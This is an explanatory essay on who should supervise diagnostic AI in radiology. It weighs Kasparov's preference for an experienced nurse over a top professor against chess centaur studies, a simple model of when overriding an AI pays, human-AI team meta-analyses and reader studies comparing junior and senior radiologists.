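# Who should supervise diagnostic AI in radiology: experienced staff or senior experts

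## Kasparov's claim and how radiology AI is used

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, made with X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). It has adopted artificial intelligence more widely than any other part of medicine. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared some 1,400 medical devices that contain AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. A hospital that buys one of these systems has to decide who will work with it, and whether that should be the most expert person available.

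Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, now advocates partnership between people and machines. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he used radiology as an example, saying he would "rather have an experienced nurse than a top-notch professor" use a powerful AI system. He said somebody with "decent knowledge" will understand that they need to add only a little to the machine's work, while a star of the profession will want to challenge it, which "destroys the communication". He had expressed the same preference in Innovation Hub's *Garry Kasparov and the game of artificial intelligence* (2018), but there he was discussing diagnostic medicine in general and made the weaker claim that a top professor "might be tempted to challenge a machine's assumptions".

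Kasparov also told Wired why he thinks the human contribution should be small. He compared a strong machine to a rifle with a range of a mile, where shifting the barrel by a millimetre moves the shot by ten metres. The comparison supports making only small interventions, but it also implies that a small human mistake does a lot of damage. It doesn't show who is more likely to shift the barrel the right way.

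Neither interview cites any study of radiologists or nurses. Kasparov's evidence comes from chess, so for radiology his remark is a hypothesis, and a compound one. It contains at least three claims that researchers can test separately:

- Senior experts override the AI (replace its answer with their own) more often than less specialised staff do.
- When the AI is strong, those overrides cost accuracy, because they spoil more right answers than they repair wrong ones.
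- A person with decent knowledge adds a little to the AI's performance, spoils less of it, and so finishes ahead of the expert.

How often people override the AI may not reflect how well they judge when to do so. A professor might override it twice as often as a nurse and be right nearly every time. A nurse might leave it alone because she judges well when to step in, or because she cannot see when it is wrong. As long as the AI is right, an observer could not tell which.

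Three questions about who works "best" with AI are also easily confused: whose accuracy it raises most, who is most accurate with it, and who catches its errors. In a hypothetical example, AI raises a junior doctor's accuracy from 60% to 78% and a senior doctor's from 85% to 88%. The junior doctor gains six times as much, but the senior doctor is still more accurate and so the better choice to sign the report. These figures don't show which of them would notice when the AI misses a tumour.

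### Who reads an image

An examination begins when a doctor has a question about a patient, such as whether a cough is caused by pneumonia. A radiographer positions the patient and takes the images. A reader (whoever interprets the images, whatever their profession) then looks through them, compares them with any earlier ones, and writes a report describing the findings and offering a conclusion. The doctor who asked the question acts on that report.

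The number of images a radiologist has to read varies widely between examinations. A chest X-ray is one or two pictures, while a contrast-enhanced CT of the abdomen has several phases, each with a hundred images or more. A senior radiologist may need 20 to 30 minutes for one patient's abdominal CT, according to Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University. Xiao gave this estimate in 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report on an AI system that the hospital helped to develop. Xiao's department handles four to five thousand CT examinations a day, and its young doctors leave the abdomen until last because they fear it most.

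Several professions are involved in this process. Nurses care for the patient and normally have no formal training in interpreting scans, though a nurse with twenty years in an emergency department will have seen many. Radiographers know how a good image should look and which artefacts spoil it, and in some countries those with further training also write reports. Residents are qualified doctors still training in radiology, and a senior colleague checks their reports. General radiologists have finished that training and read images of any part of the body, while subspecialists concentrate on one part, such as the breast or the brain.

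Kasparov's professor is presumably a subspecialist. His nurse can be classed as experienced staff, along with radiographers and general clinicians who have long practice but are not specialists in reading the images concerned. An experiment that compares senior radiologists with junior ones is only a rough stand-in for his comparison, because even a junior radiologist has had years of formal training in reading images and the nurse has had none.

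### What the software produces, and what it means to supervise it

At their simplest, AI tools output either a number, such as a 7% probability that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) shows cancer, or an alert that moves an urgent scan up the queue. Many also mark the suspicious region with an outline or a heat map. The newest tools draft a report, which a radiologist edits and signs.

Each form of output gives the human reader a different task. A reader can look at a marked region and form an opinion of it within seconds. A probability alone gives the reader nothing to look at, and it is rarely clear how the neural networks behind these tools reach an answer. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told Knowable Magazine that this leaves doubt about whether the AI's finding is a false alarm or the radiologist has missed something subtle. The danger with a draft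 report is omission, because the reader has to search the whole scan to find what the text leaves out.

Tools also differ in breadth. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a press release from an American radiology software company, notes that most products perform a single task, such as flagging a possible bleed in the brain, and leave the radiologist to find everything else. Some developers now train broader models on radiology images and reports to cover a whole examination. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini are a third category. Their makers built them to handle every kind of question, and they also accept scans.

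"Supervise" can also mean several things. Assisted reading fits Kasparov's remark best: the reader interprets the image with the AI's output in view and takes responsibility for the result. A department can instead have the person and the AI read separately and call in a supervisor to arbitrate only when they disagree. Or, within legal limits that vary by country, the AI may read some examinations alone while a person audits samples of its work and decides when to switch it off. An arbiter has to be right about difficult images, while an auditor needs patience and an understanding of error rates, but perhaps little skill at reading individual scans. An experienced nurse could therefore plausibly be a better auditor than a professor and still be the wrong person to arbitrate.

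Even within assisted reading, people in the field disagree with Kasparov about how much doctors should challenge the AI. Xiao wants the doctor to read first and the AI to check afterwards. The doctor then compares the two readings and asks why whenever the AI found something the doctor missed. Xiao worries that young doctors write reports of nearly senior quality with the AI's help but drop back to their own level without it. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic, told Knowable Magazine that departments should track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. She considers too few challenges as much a warning sign as too many, and would talk to radiologists who accepted the AI's answer 99% of the time when it was right only 95% of the time.

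### Measuring accuracy

Whether an override helps depends on the errors it removes and the errors it creates, and medicine counts two kinds of error separately. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have cancer. The share who have the disease, here 2%, is the prevalence. Knowing that there are 20 requires a reference standard, meaning the answer against which one scores a reading: a biopsy result, for instance, or the verdict of a panel of specialists. Suppose that an AI tool sorts the patients like this:

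| | Cancer (20) | No cancer (980) |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 18 | 98 |
| AI clears the scan | 2 | 882 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the tool flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, here 882 out of 980, also 90%. Fewer than one in six of the 116 flags is a real cancer, because healthy patients far outnumber diseased ones. With the same tool and a prevalence of 20%, about 69% of the flags would be real. To save time, researchers often include a larger share of diseased cases in their experiments than clinics see, so a reader's habit of dismissing flags may do harm in the laboratory and good in the clinic, or the reverse.

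If a reader then reviews the 116 flags and dismisses 60 of the false alarms and one of the real cancers, total errors fall from 100 to 41, but one more patient goes home with an undetected tumour. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary follow-up examination, which can't be determined by counting errors. Accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) is a particularly poor guide here, because declaring all 1,000 patients healthy would be 98% accurate, compared with 90% for the tool.

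Most tools compute a score for each scan and flag the scan if its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores rank patients with cancer above those without, independent of any threshold. Pairing each of the 20 cancer patients with each of the 980 others gives 19,600 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the cancer patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A tool with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

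The reference standard is also worth questioning, especially when a study compares experts with other staff. If a panel of senior radiologists decides the correct answers, a senior radiologist who shares their training and habits may score well partly by agreeing with them. Using biopsy results as the standard would avoid giving senior radiologists this advantage.

### How strong imaging AI is in 2026

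Kasparov's argument concerns a *powerful* system, so it matters whether hospitals have one. The best-known benchmark for general models comes from Ashoka University in India. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 deliberately hard cases and asked for the single most specific diagnosis in each. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the same team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's model reached 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs in a more deliberate mode.

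The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the 2026 version of the test, RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases. Each model must state its confidence and may answer that it does not know. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On raw accuracy, however, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The strongest models now differ from the specialists more in their confidence when wrong than in how often they are right. This is a problem for a supervisor with only "decent knowledge", who might otherwise rely on the model's confidence to decide when to step in.

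Other tests of general models gave different results, mostly because the tasks differed. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.5% of 94 multiple-choice ultrasound quizzes correctly, against a median of 59% for the quiz site's subscribers, who are mainly radiologists and trainees. The quizzes, however, supplied preselected, informative images and a list of possible answers. *ABRA* (2026) removed that help and gave ten general models control of the software in which radiologists view scans, which they operated well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect outcome score of 1.00 for marking lesions when the benchmark supplied the correct findings, but scored 0.02 when it had to find the lesions itself. The best of the ten models scored 0.25 on that unaided task.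 On assigning BI-RADS categories, the standard grades of suspicion for breast findings, the best unaided score was 0.64.

The errors have a pattern that a supervisor could use. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, ran seven frontier systems on 32 real patient cases, each chosen for a feature that defeats pattern-matching, and concluded that the models stop reading at the first finding. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that some systems answer questions about a chest X-ray without using the image. To catch either kind of error, a supervisor has to keep looking at the image after the AI has given a plausible answer.

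Kasparov probably did not have a general chatbot in mind, and models trained on radiology do better. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (Sidharthan, 2026) describes one such model, NeuroVFM, which still needs validation across more health systems. For chest X-rays, much of the evidence comes from vendors. One vendor, harrison.ai, claims in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that its model was the only one it evaluated to meet the pass mark on a simulation of the FRCR, the British specialist examination. A study by radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham, which the company recounts in *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, is more useful. On 212 chest X-rays, the radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the draft reports from an earlier Harrison model and between 16% and 57% of those from its rivals, so they did not accept at least 24.5% of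 the drafts from even the best system.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies makes a larger claim for its own investigational models. It reports that on 100,000 chest X-rays that radiologists had already read without AI, the models added findings that expert panels confirmed, raising detection by an average of 43.4% across ten conditions. The panels did not know whether a finding came from the AI or the original report, which strengthens the design. But the figure does not account for findings that the radiologists caught and the models missed, and the company has an interest in the result.

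Narrow tools can also be powerful because they find what radiologists do not look for. DAMO PANDA, from the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, searches for pancreatic cancer on CT scans without contrast, where the tumour is almost invisible to the eye. In a retrospective check of 20,530 people, it found 31 lesions that clinicians had missed, according to 新智元. A professor may be little better able than a nurse to confirm or refute such a flag by eye, and the sensible response for either would be to order a further test. Narrow systems for mammography raise more of an organisational question. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) treats AI as a means of triage, sorting examinations before people spend time on them.

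The most direct recent comparison with specialists comes from DAMO RADAR, which Xiao's hospital developed with Alibaba. According to the abstract of *RADAR*, the system learned to recognise 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures from more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced abdominal CT examinations and doctors' reports on them. 新智元 gives an average AUC of 0.913 at Xiao's hospital and about 0.895 at eight others. For the four cancers where pathology was the reference standard, the AUC was between 0.891 and 0.984.

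In a reading test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of them and less accurate than three, all senior. Kasparov's premise that the AI is the stronger reader therefore holds for most of those radiologists, but not for the top three, whom he would keep away from the machine. Even a radiologist who is less accurate on average can catch findings that the AI misses. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that if an AI detects 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist detects 90%, the radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the AI missed. Depending on how much their misses overlap, the two together could find between 95% and 100% of the nodules, provided that the radiologist does not drop a correct finding because the AI failed to flag it.

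## The case from chess, and when overriding a machine pays

Kasparov formed his view of experts and machines at two chess events that let players use computers. He invented the format of the first, which he called Advanced Chess. After losing to Deep Blue, he reasoned that computers were strong where people were weak, and vice versa, so the two might do better as partners than as opponents. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each played with a PC running the chess software of their choice, and could consult a database of a few million past games.

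Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled drawing 3–3 with Topalov when both used computers, a month after beating him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He explained that he normally calculated tactics better than Topalov, but the software now did that work for both of them. The explanation is plausible, though six fast games are thin evidence. It also accounts only for the weaker player catching up with the stronger one, not for the nurse overtaking the professor.

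The second event seemed to go further. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers, and the prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters. Teams of people with computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. Their skill was in "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into a position. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, "strong human + machine + inferior process". This is Kasparov's law, which researchers have since tested in radiology.

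The amateurs and the grandmasters differed in both chess skill and how they used their computers, and Kasparov credits the amateurs' win to their better process. Nobody tested whether the amateurs would still have won if the grandmasters had used the same process. So his law is no reason to prefer a weak human to a strong one if a hospital can teach both the same process. The law also generalises from a single winning team.

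The remark about the nurse and the professor adds a claim about temperament, that the professor will want to challenge the machine and the nurse will not. Kasparov's account of the 2005 tournament does not suggest that the grandmasters lost because they rejected good advice. The amateurs also added more than "only a little". They ran three machines and pushed them to search deeper, which is closer to challenging a machine than to leaving it alone.

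Kasparov came closer to the later remark in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), where he called himself a very good chess player but "not a very good operator". His ideal operator was "still a decent chess player, not necessarily a very strong chess player", running two or three machines. He said that working out the most effective combination of human and machine skills is what makes a great operator. He gave no reason to think that nurses have more of this ability than professors do.

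One of his own examples suggests the opposite. In the Wired interview he said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, overrates bishops relative to knights, and that anyone assisting a rival program should steer it towards positions where this error matters. This is the kind of small nudge he recommends, but it took a very strong player to think of it. A radiologist who knew that an AI tends to miss one type of tumour would contribute something similar.

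### Whether chess skill helps a player who has an engine

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared how the same 112 chess players did with and without machines in three kinds of official tournament between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary games the players had no help. In "centaur" games they could consult a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and finds the best moves. In engine games the program played by itself, and the human only selected it, tuned its settings and maintained it. The researchers measured chess skill by Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's past results.

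In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. Once the players had engines, that advantage all but disappeared:

| | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each player's turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Effect of the human's rating on the result | Large | Negligible | None found |

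Too little data could also produce a null result, so Krakowski and colleagues ran a second analysis to check whether that explained theirs. They found strong evidence that any effect was trivially small.

Human skill probably stopped mattering because the engines were so much better than the players. The players' ratings averaged just over 1,800, and their engines' averaged 3,155. The two scales are not quite comparable, but if they were, the average player would be expected to score less than one point in 2,000 games against the average engine under the usual Elo formula. Few imaging tools are that much better than the people who use them.

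These results support Kasparov's view in part, since a grandmaster seems to bring no advantage to a partnership with a strong engine. But the study doesn't show that grandmasters do worse than amateurs, as the remark about the professor implies. The only sign that they do is a negative link between players' chess ratings and their record in engine tournaments, based on 84 observations and just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

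Past success in centaur games did predict results, even after the researchers allowed for how many such games a player had played. The researchers also traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1,994, a little below the threshold for the American "expert" title. The nearest hospital equivalent of these winners may be a medical physicist or whoever runs the imaging software. Like the winners, an experienced nurse has a modest knowledge of the specialist's subject, but usually lacks their technical training.

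As engines improved, human-engine teams shifted their attention from choosing moves to choosing and tuning the engine, and strong players gradually left. The average rating in centaur tournaments fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. In 2017 Kasparov was still sure that a person with several programs would beat the best single program. By 2020 he told Wired that every chess program was too strong for humans, and he described people as shepherds who nudge a flock of algorithms. The tournament records stop in 2017, before engines with neural networks won the engine championships of 2019 and 2020, so the records can't show whether a person adds anything to today's engines.

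Radiology has not reached that stage. Abdominal CT in 2026 looks more like chess in 2003, when Kasparov could still tie matches against two commercial programs. In DAMO RADAR's reading test, the three best radiologists still beat the AI.

### What does not carry over to radiology

Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game" because both players have all the data all the time. An imaging AI often receives only the scan, which may not show the lung operation the patient had last year or the ten kilograms lost since spring. Someone who has this information can be right to overrule a machine that is better at reading the image, so human judgement has a source of value in radiology that it lacks in chess. It isn't obvious which of Kasparov's two candidates this favours. The nurse may have spoken to the patient that morning, but the professor has a better idea of what the history implies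 for a shadow on the liver.

Chess players also find out quickly whether they were right. Every game has a result, and a stronger engine can grade each move afterwards, as Krakowski and colleagues did for the games they studied. Over hundreds of games, an operator can learn when to trust a program. In radiology, the correct diagnosis may emerge months later or at another hospital, or it may never be confirmed.

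The limited feedback that readers get tends to be lopsided. If a reader reports a tumour that the AI did not flag, a biopsy will often show within weeks whether the reader was right. If the reader dismisses a flag, there may be no further investigation, and the reader learns of a mistake only if the patient comes back with a larger tumour. Either a professor or a nurse could therefore spend years wrongly dismissing flags without finding out.

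The amateurs' procedure doesn't transfer easily to radiology either. They could keep running their engines to analyze a position further, but a typical imaging tool returns one score per scan, so a reader who is unsure can't get more analysis from it. Every loss in chess also counts the same, while a missed cancer and a false alarm are not equally bad.

### The value of an override

It helps to begin without that complication. Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer, that both kinds of error cost the same, and that the reader sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or overrides it. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of all cases in which the reader overrides it, and q the share of those overrides that are right. With only two possible answers, a right override always replaces a wrong answer, and a wrong override always replaces a right one. The reader therefore repairs a share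 rq of all cases and spoils a share r(1 − q), so that

final accuracy = p + rq − r(1 − q) = p + r(2q − 1).

Overriding pays if q is above one half. The frequency of overriding, r, only makes the gain or the loss bigger. Take 1,000 cases, an AI that is right on 900 of them, and three possible supervisors:

| Supervisor | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
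| A | 120 | 50 | 70 | 880 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 6 | 908 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 20 | 940 |

Kasparov expects the professor to be A and the nurse to be B. But the professor might equally be C, who overrides the AI four times as often as B and adds five times as much. A supervisor can also contribute more than B with a lower success rate on overrides. For example, a supervisor who made 80 overrides and got 52 right would have a success rate of 65%, against B's 70%, but would bring the total to 924 correct answers.

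Getting q above one half is hard. When the AI is right on 90% of cases, overrides made at random will be right only 10% of the time, so the reader has to pick out cases in which the AI is much more error-prone than usual. The odds start at 9 to 1 that the AI is right, so whatever makes the reader suspicious has to be more than nine times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. For an AI with 99% accuracy, the factor is 99. I think this is the best argument for overriding the AI sparingly, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more accurate.

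 It applies to the nurse as much as to the professor, though.

The reader's own accuracy matters too. Someone who reads every scan independently and keeps their own answer whenever the AI disagrees will be exactly as accurate as they would be alone. By the formula, their overrides are right more than half the time only if they are more accurate than the AI. A professor who is right 93% of the time can therefore override an AI that is right 90% of the time at every disagreement and still outperform it, but gains nothing from its help. A nurse who is right 70% of the time would do worse than the AI this way, and has to know which few disagreements to act on. Measuring how well real readers make that choice requires experiments.

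Many scans have more than two possible diagnoses, so the reader and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Overrides that replace one wrong diagnosis with another don't change the number of correct diagnoses. The gain from overriding is therefore the share of cases where the reader corrects the AI's mistake minus the share where the reader replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

### When a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm

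Suppose a missed cancer is c times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold of one half then becomes two thresholds, one for changing the machine's reading from positive to negative and one for changing it from negative to positive.

Suppose an override is right with probability q, and a missed cancer does c times as much harm as a false alarm. If the AI clears a scan and the reader calls it suspicious, a right override prevents a missed cancer and a wrong one creates a false alarm. Overriding therefore reduces harm on average when qc > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + c). If the AI flags a scan and the reader dismisses the flag, a right override prevents a false alarm and a wrong one misses a cancer, so overriding reduces harm on average only when q > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, both thresholds are one half. With c = 20, a figure chosen only for illustration, readers need to be right more than about 5% of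 the time when they add findings and about 95% of the time when they dismiss flags.

The same three supervisors now look very different. The table counts the net benefit of their overrides in units of one avoided false alarm, first if every override adds a finding and then if every override dismisses a flag. (It assumes a test set with many cancers in it, since a clinic would rarely have 50 missed cancers in 1,000 scans.)

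| Supervisor | Equal costs | c = 20, all overrides add findings | c = 20, all overrides dismiss flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | +930 | −1,350 |
| B | +8 | +274 | −106 |
| C | +40 | +1,180 | −340 |

When the overrides add findings, A, who looked like the worst supervisor, does more than three times as much good as the cautious B. When they dismiss flags, all three do harm, and B does the least because B intervenes least. So Kasparov's worry about the professor who challenges the machine needs to account for whether the professor is adding findings or dismissing flags. A professor who distrusts the AI's all-clears may be worth having even if most of those suspicions turn out to be wrong, but one who dismisses its flags has to be right nearly every time.

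A reader can meet that standard. The reader who reviewed 116 flags from a screening tool dismissed 60 false alarms and one real cancer. Those dismissals were right 60 times out of 61, or 98.4%, so they did more good than harm as long as a missed cancer is less than 60 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up examination. Being good at reading images doesn't help anyone decide what c should be. A supervisor whose own value for c differs from the hospital's will override the tool at the wrong points, however well they judge the odds.

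### Experiments on human-AI teams

Experiments can test whether people's overrides do more good than harm. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

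On average, the teams did worse than whichever party was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). They did do better than the human alone (+0.64). The overall average hides a split:

| Which party was better alone | Team compared with the better party (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

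In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these experiments largely test how well people judge when to override it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

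This fits Kasparov's claim that overriding a strong AI reduces accuracy, but it fits poorly with his preference for the nurse. If people who are better at the task are also better at judging the machine, the person most likely to improve on the AI is someone who reads scans better than it does, which the professor is more likely to do. The evidence is indirect because the split compares tasks and experiments rather than experts and novices on the same scans. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant had no significant effect.

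Vaccaro and colleagues note that rare errors in high-stakes work such as radiology can be extremely harmful (in the terms used above, c is large). People may therefore be worth including if they prevent some of those errors, even where the AI's higher average accuracy would otherwise favor leaving them out.

The meta-analysis is also ageing. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of its experiments predate the frontier language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously, and about 98% of that variation came from something other than sampling error. Margondai and colleagues conclude that the averages describe those experiments and not necessarily work with current systems. The age of the systems is perhaps less of a problem in radiology than elsewhere, since many imaging tools are still classifiers that return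 a score. It matters more for tools that draft reports. Drafting resembles what Vaccaro and colleagues call creation tasks, in which human-AI teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.19), but there were too few such results to rule out no difference.

Very few of the pooled experiments tested Kasparov's law by changing the process. Only three divided the task between human and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain (+0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87). A later Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer example, although it tested fact-checking rather than reading scans. An AI judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate and was right on 87.7% of them. The majority vote of online workers was right on 80.6%. By the split in the meta-analysis, adding these less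 accurate humans should have reduced accuracy.

The researchers, rather than the workers, decided when the AI could be overridden. They accepted its answer whenever its confidence was above a threshold and gave the workers the other 280 sentences. The workers got 71.3% of these right and the AI 60.5%. This net gain of about 30 sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. When the workers also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, although the evidence stopped helping as they gained practice.

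So people who were less accurate than the machine improved on its results because a rule sent them the right cases, and their temperament had little to do with it. The rule depended on the AI being less confident when it was more likely to be wrong. The general models tested on the RadLE 2.0 radiology benchmark were often confident in their wrong answers. With such a model, the same rule would leave many errors without human review.

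## Experiments comparing radiologists by experience

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that people who are good at a task also judge an AI's advice on it well, but that conclusion comes from comparing different tasks. Radiology researchers can test this more directly by giving junior and senior doctors the same scans. In the usual experiment, called a multi-reader, multi-case study, readers interpret a set of scans first without the AI's output and then with it. The researchers score both readings against the reference standard and attribute the difference to the AI.

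Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies of this kind. Most separated the two readings by one week to six months so that readers would forget the scans. In four, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output straight away and could then revise their answer. A second look at a scan can help even without AI, so some of the improvement in those four may not be due to the software. The studies were small, with a median of between five and six readers, and on average about half of the test scans showed cancer.

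The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that trainees, junior doctors and other non-specialists generally improve most with AI, which narrows the gap with experts but doesn't close it.

### How much juniors and seniors gain

*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 17 studies. AI raised doctors' sensitivity from 73% to 87% and left specificity almost unchanged. Juniors gained 21 percentage points of sensitivity (95% confidence interval 14 to 28) and seniors gained 10 (−2 to 23).

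Zhang and colleagues describe the difference between juniors and seniors as statistically significant, but that is hard to reconcile with their own intervals. If the two estimates are independent, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and a p-value of roughly 0.13. Juniors probably do gain more at finding fractures, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The junior group also included interns and emergency physicians, so the comparison is not only between radiologists.

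Zhao and colleagues divided readers of cancer scans by years of experience:

| Experience | Sensitivity, alone → with AI | Specificity, alone → with AI | Gain, averaging the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% → 77% | 88% → 91% | 9 points |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% → 77% | 79% → 89% | 12 points |
| 10 years or more | 77% → 85% | 88% → 93% | 6.5 points |

The least experienced readers gained the most in sensitivity, but only by one point. The middle group gained the most when sensitivity and specificity are averaged, which amounts to assuming that half the patients have cancer. These rankings could easily change, because the three groups come from partly different studies, many of which had only one reader in a group.

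*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, also found the largest gain in the middle experience group. With AI, sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents, from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents, and from 68.5% to 70.5% for consultants. The consultants' gain was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval extended to 6.4 points, so they may have gained as much as the junior residents.

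Language models have produced the same general pattern. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* describes a 2026 brain MRI study by Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues, in which a model's help improved accuracy less the more experience readers had. However, Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* reports a study from the same year in which readers benefited across experience levels.

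In other experiments, juniors gained no more from AI than seniors did. In *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy* (2026), neuroradiologists predicted which stroke patients would develop dangerous brain swelling after clot removal. With AI, the seniors' AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.763 and the juniors' from 0.647 to 0.678. The paper's percentages correspond to 86 patients, of whom the seniors got five more right with AI and the juniors four more. Seniors also benefited more in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction* (2025), where six radiologists looked for early failure of transplanted livers. Without AI, the seniors had done no better than the juniors, and the AI outperformed all six by about 30%. In *OTC-NET* (2025), on ovarian masses, the junior and the senior radiologist gained about equally and the one with intermediate experience gained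 nothing.

The findings are confusing partly because studies define "junior" differently. Among the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, one on ovarian tumours classed a radiologist with 13 years of experience as junior, while one on prostate cancer put anyone with more than three years in its most experienced group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of lung nodules on CT, reports that sensitivity rose by 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors, but the figure for seniors comes from one study. The paper warns against taking the difference as evidence that juniors benefit more.

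### General radiologists and breast specialists

Kasparov's comparison concerns specialism at least as much as years of practice. The Korean AI-STREAM study, which published preliminary results in 2025, compared breast radiologists with general radiologists who had read relatively few mammograms. *The AI-STREAM Study*, a post describing the research, reports that the final analysis covered 24,543 women in the national screening programme. Breast specialists read each woman's mammogram without AI and then again with it. The general radiologists took part in a separate simulation, which HospiMedica's *AI-Powered Mammography Screening Boosts Cancer Detection in Single-Reader Settings* describes as retrospective.

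| Reader | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| General radiologists alone | 95 | 3.87 |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 4.89 |
| Breast specialists alone | 123 | 5.01 |
| AI alone | about 128 | 5.21 |
| Breast specialists with AI | 140 | 5.70 |

With AI, general radiologists found 26.4% more cancers and breast specialists found 13.8% more. The difference is smaller in absolute numbers, 25 additional cancers against 17, because the general radiologists found fewer cancers without AI. Even with AI, they found slightly fewer than the specialists did without it.

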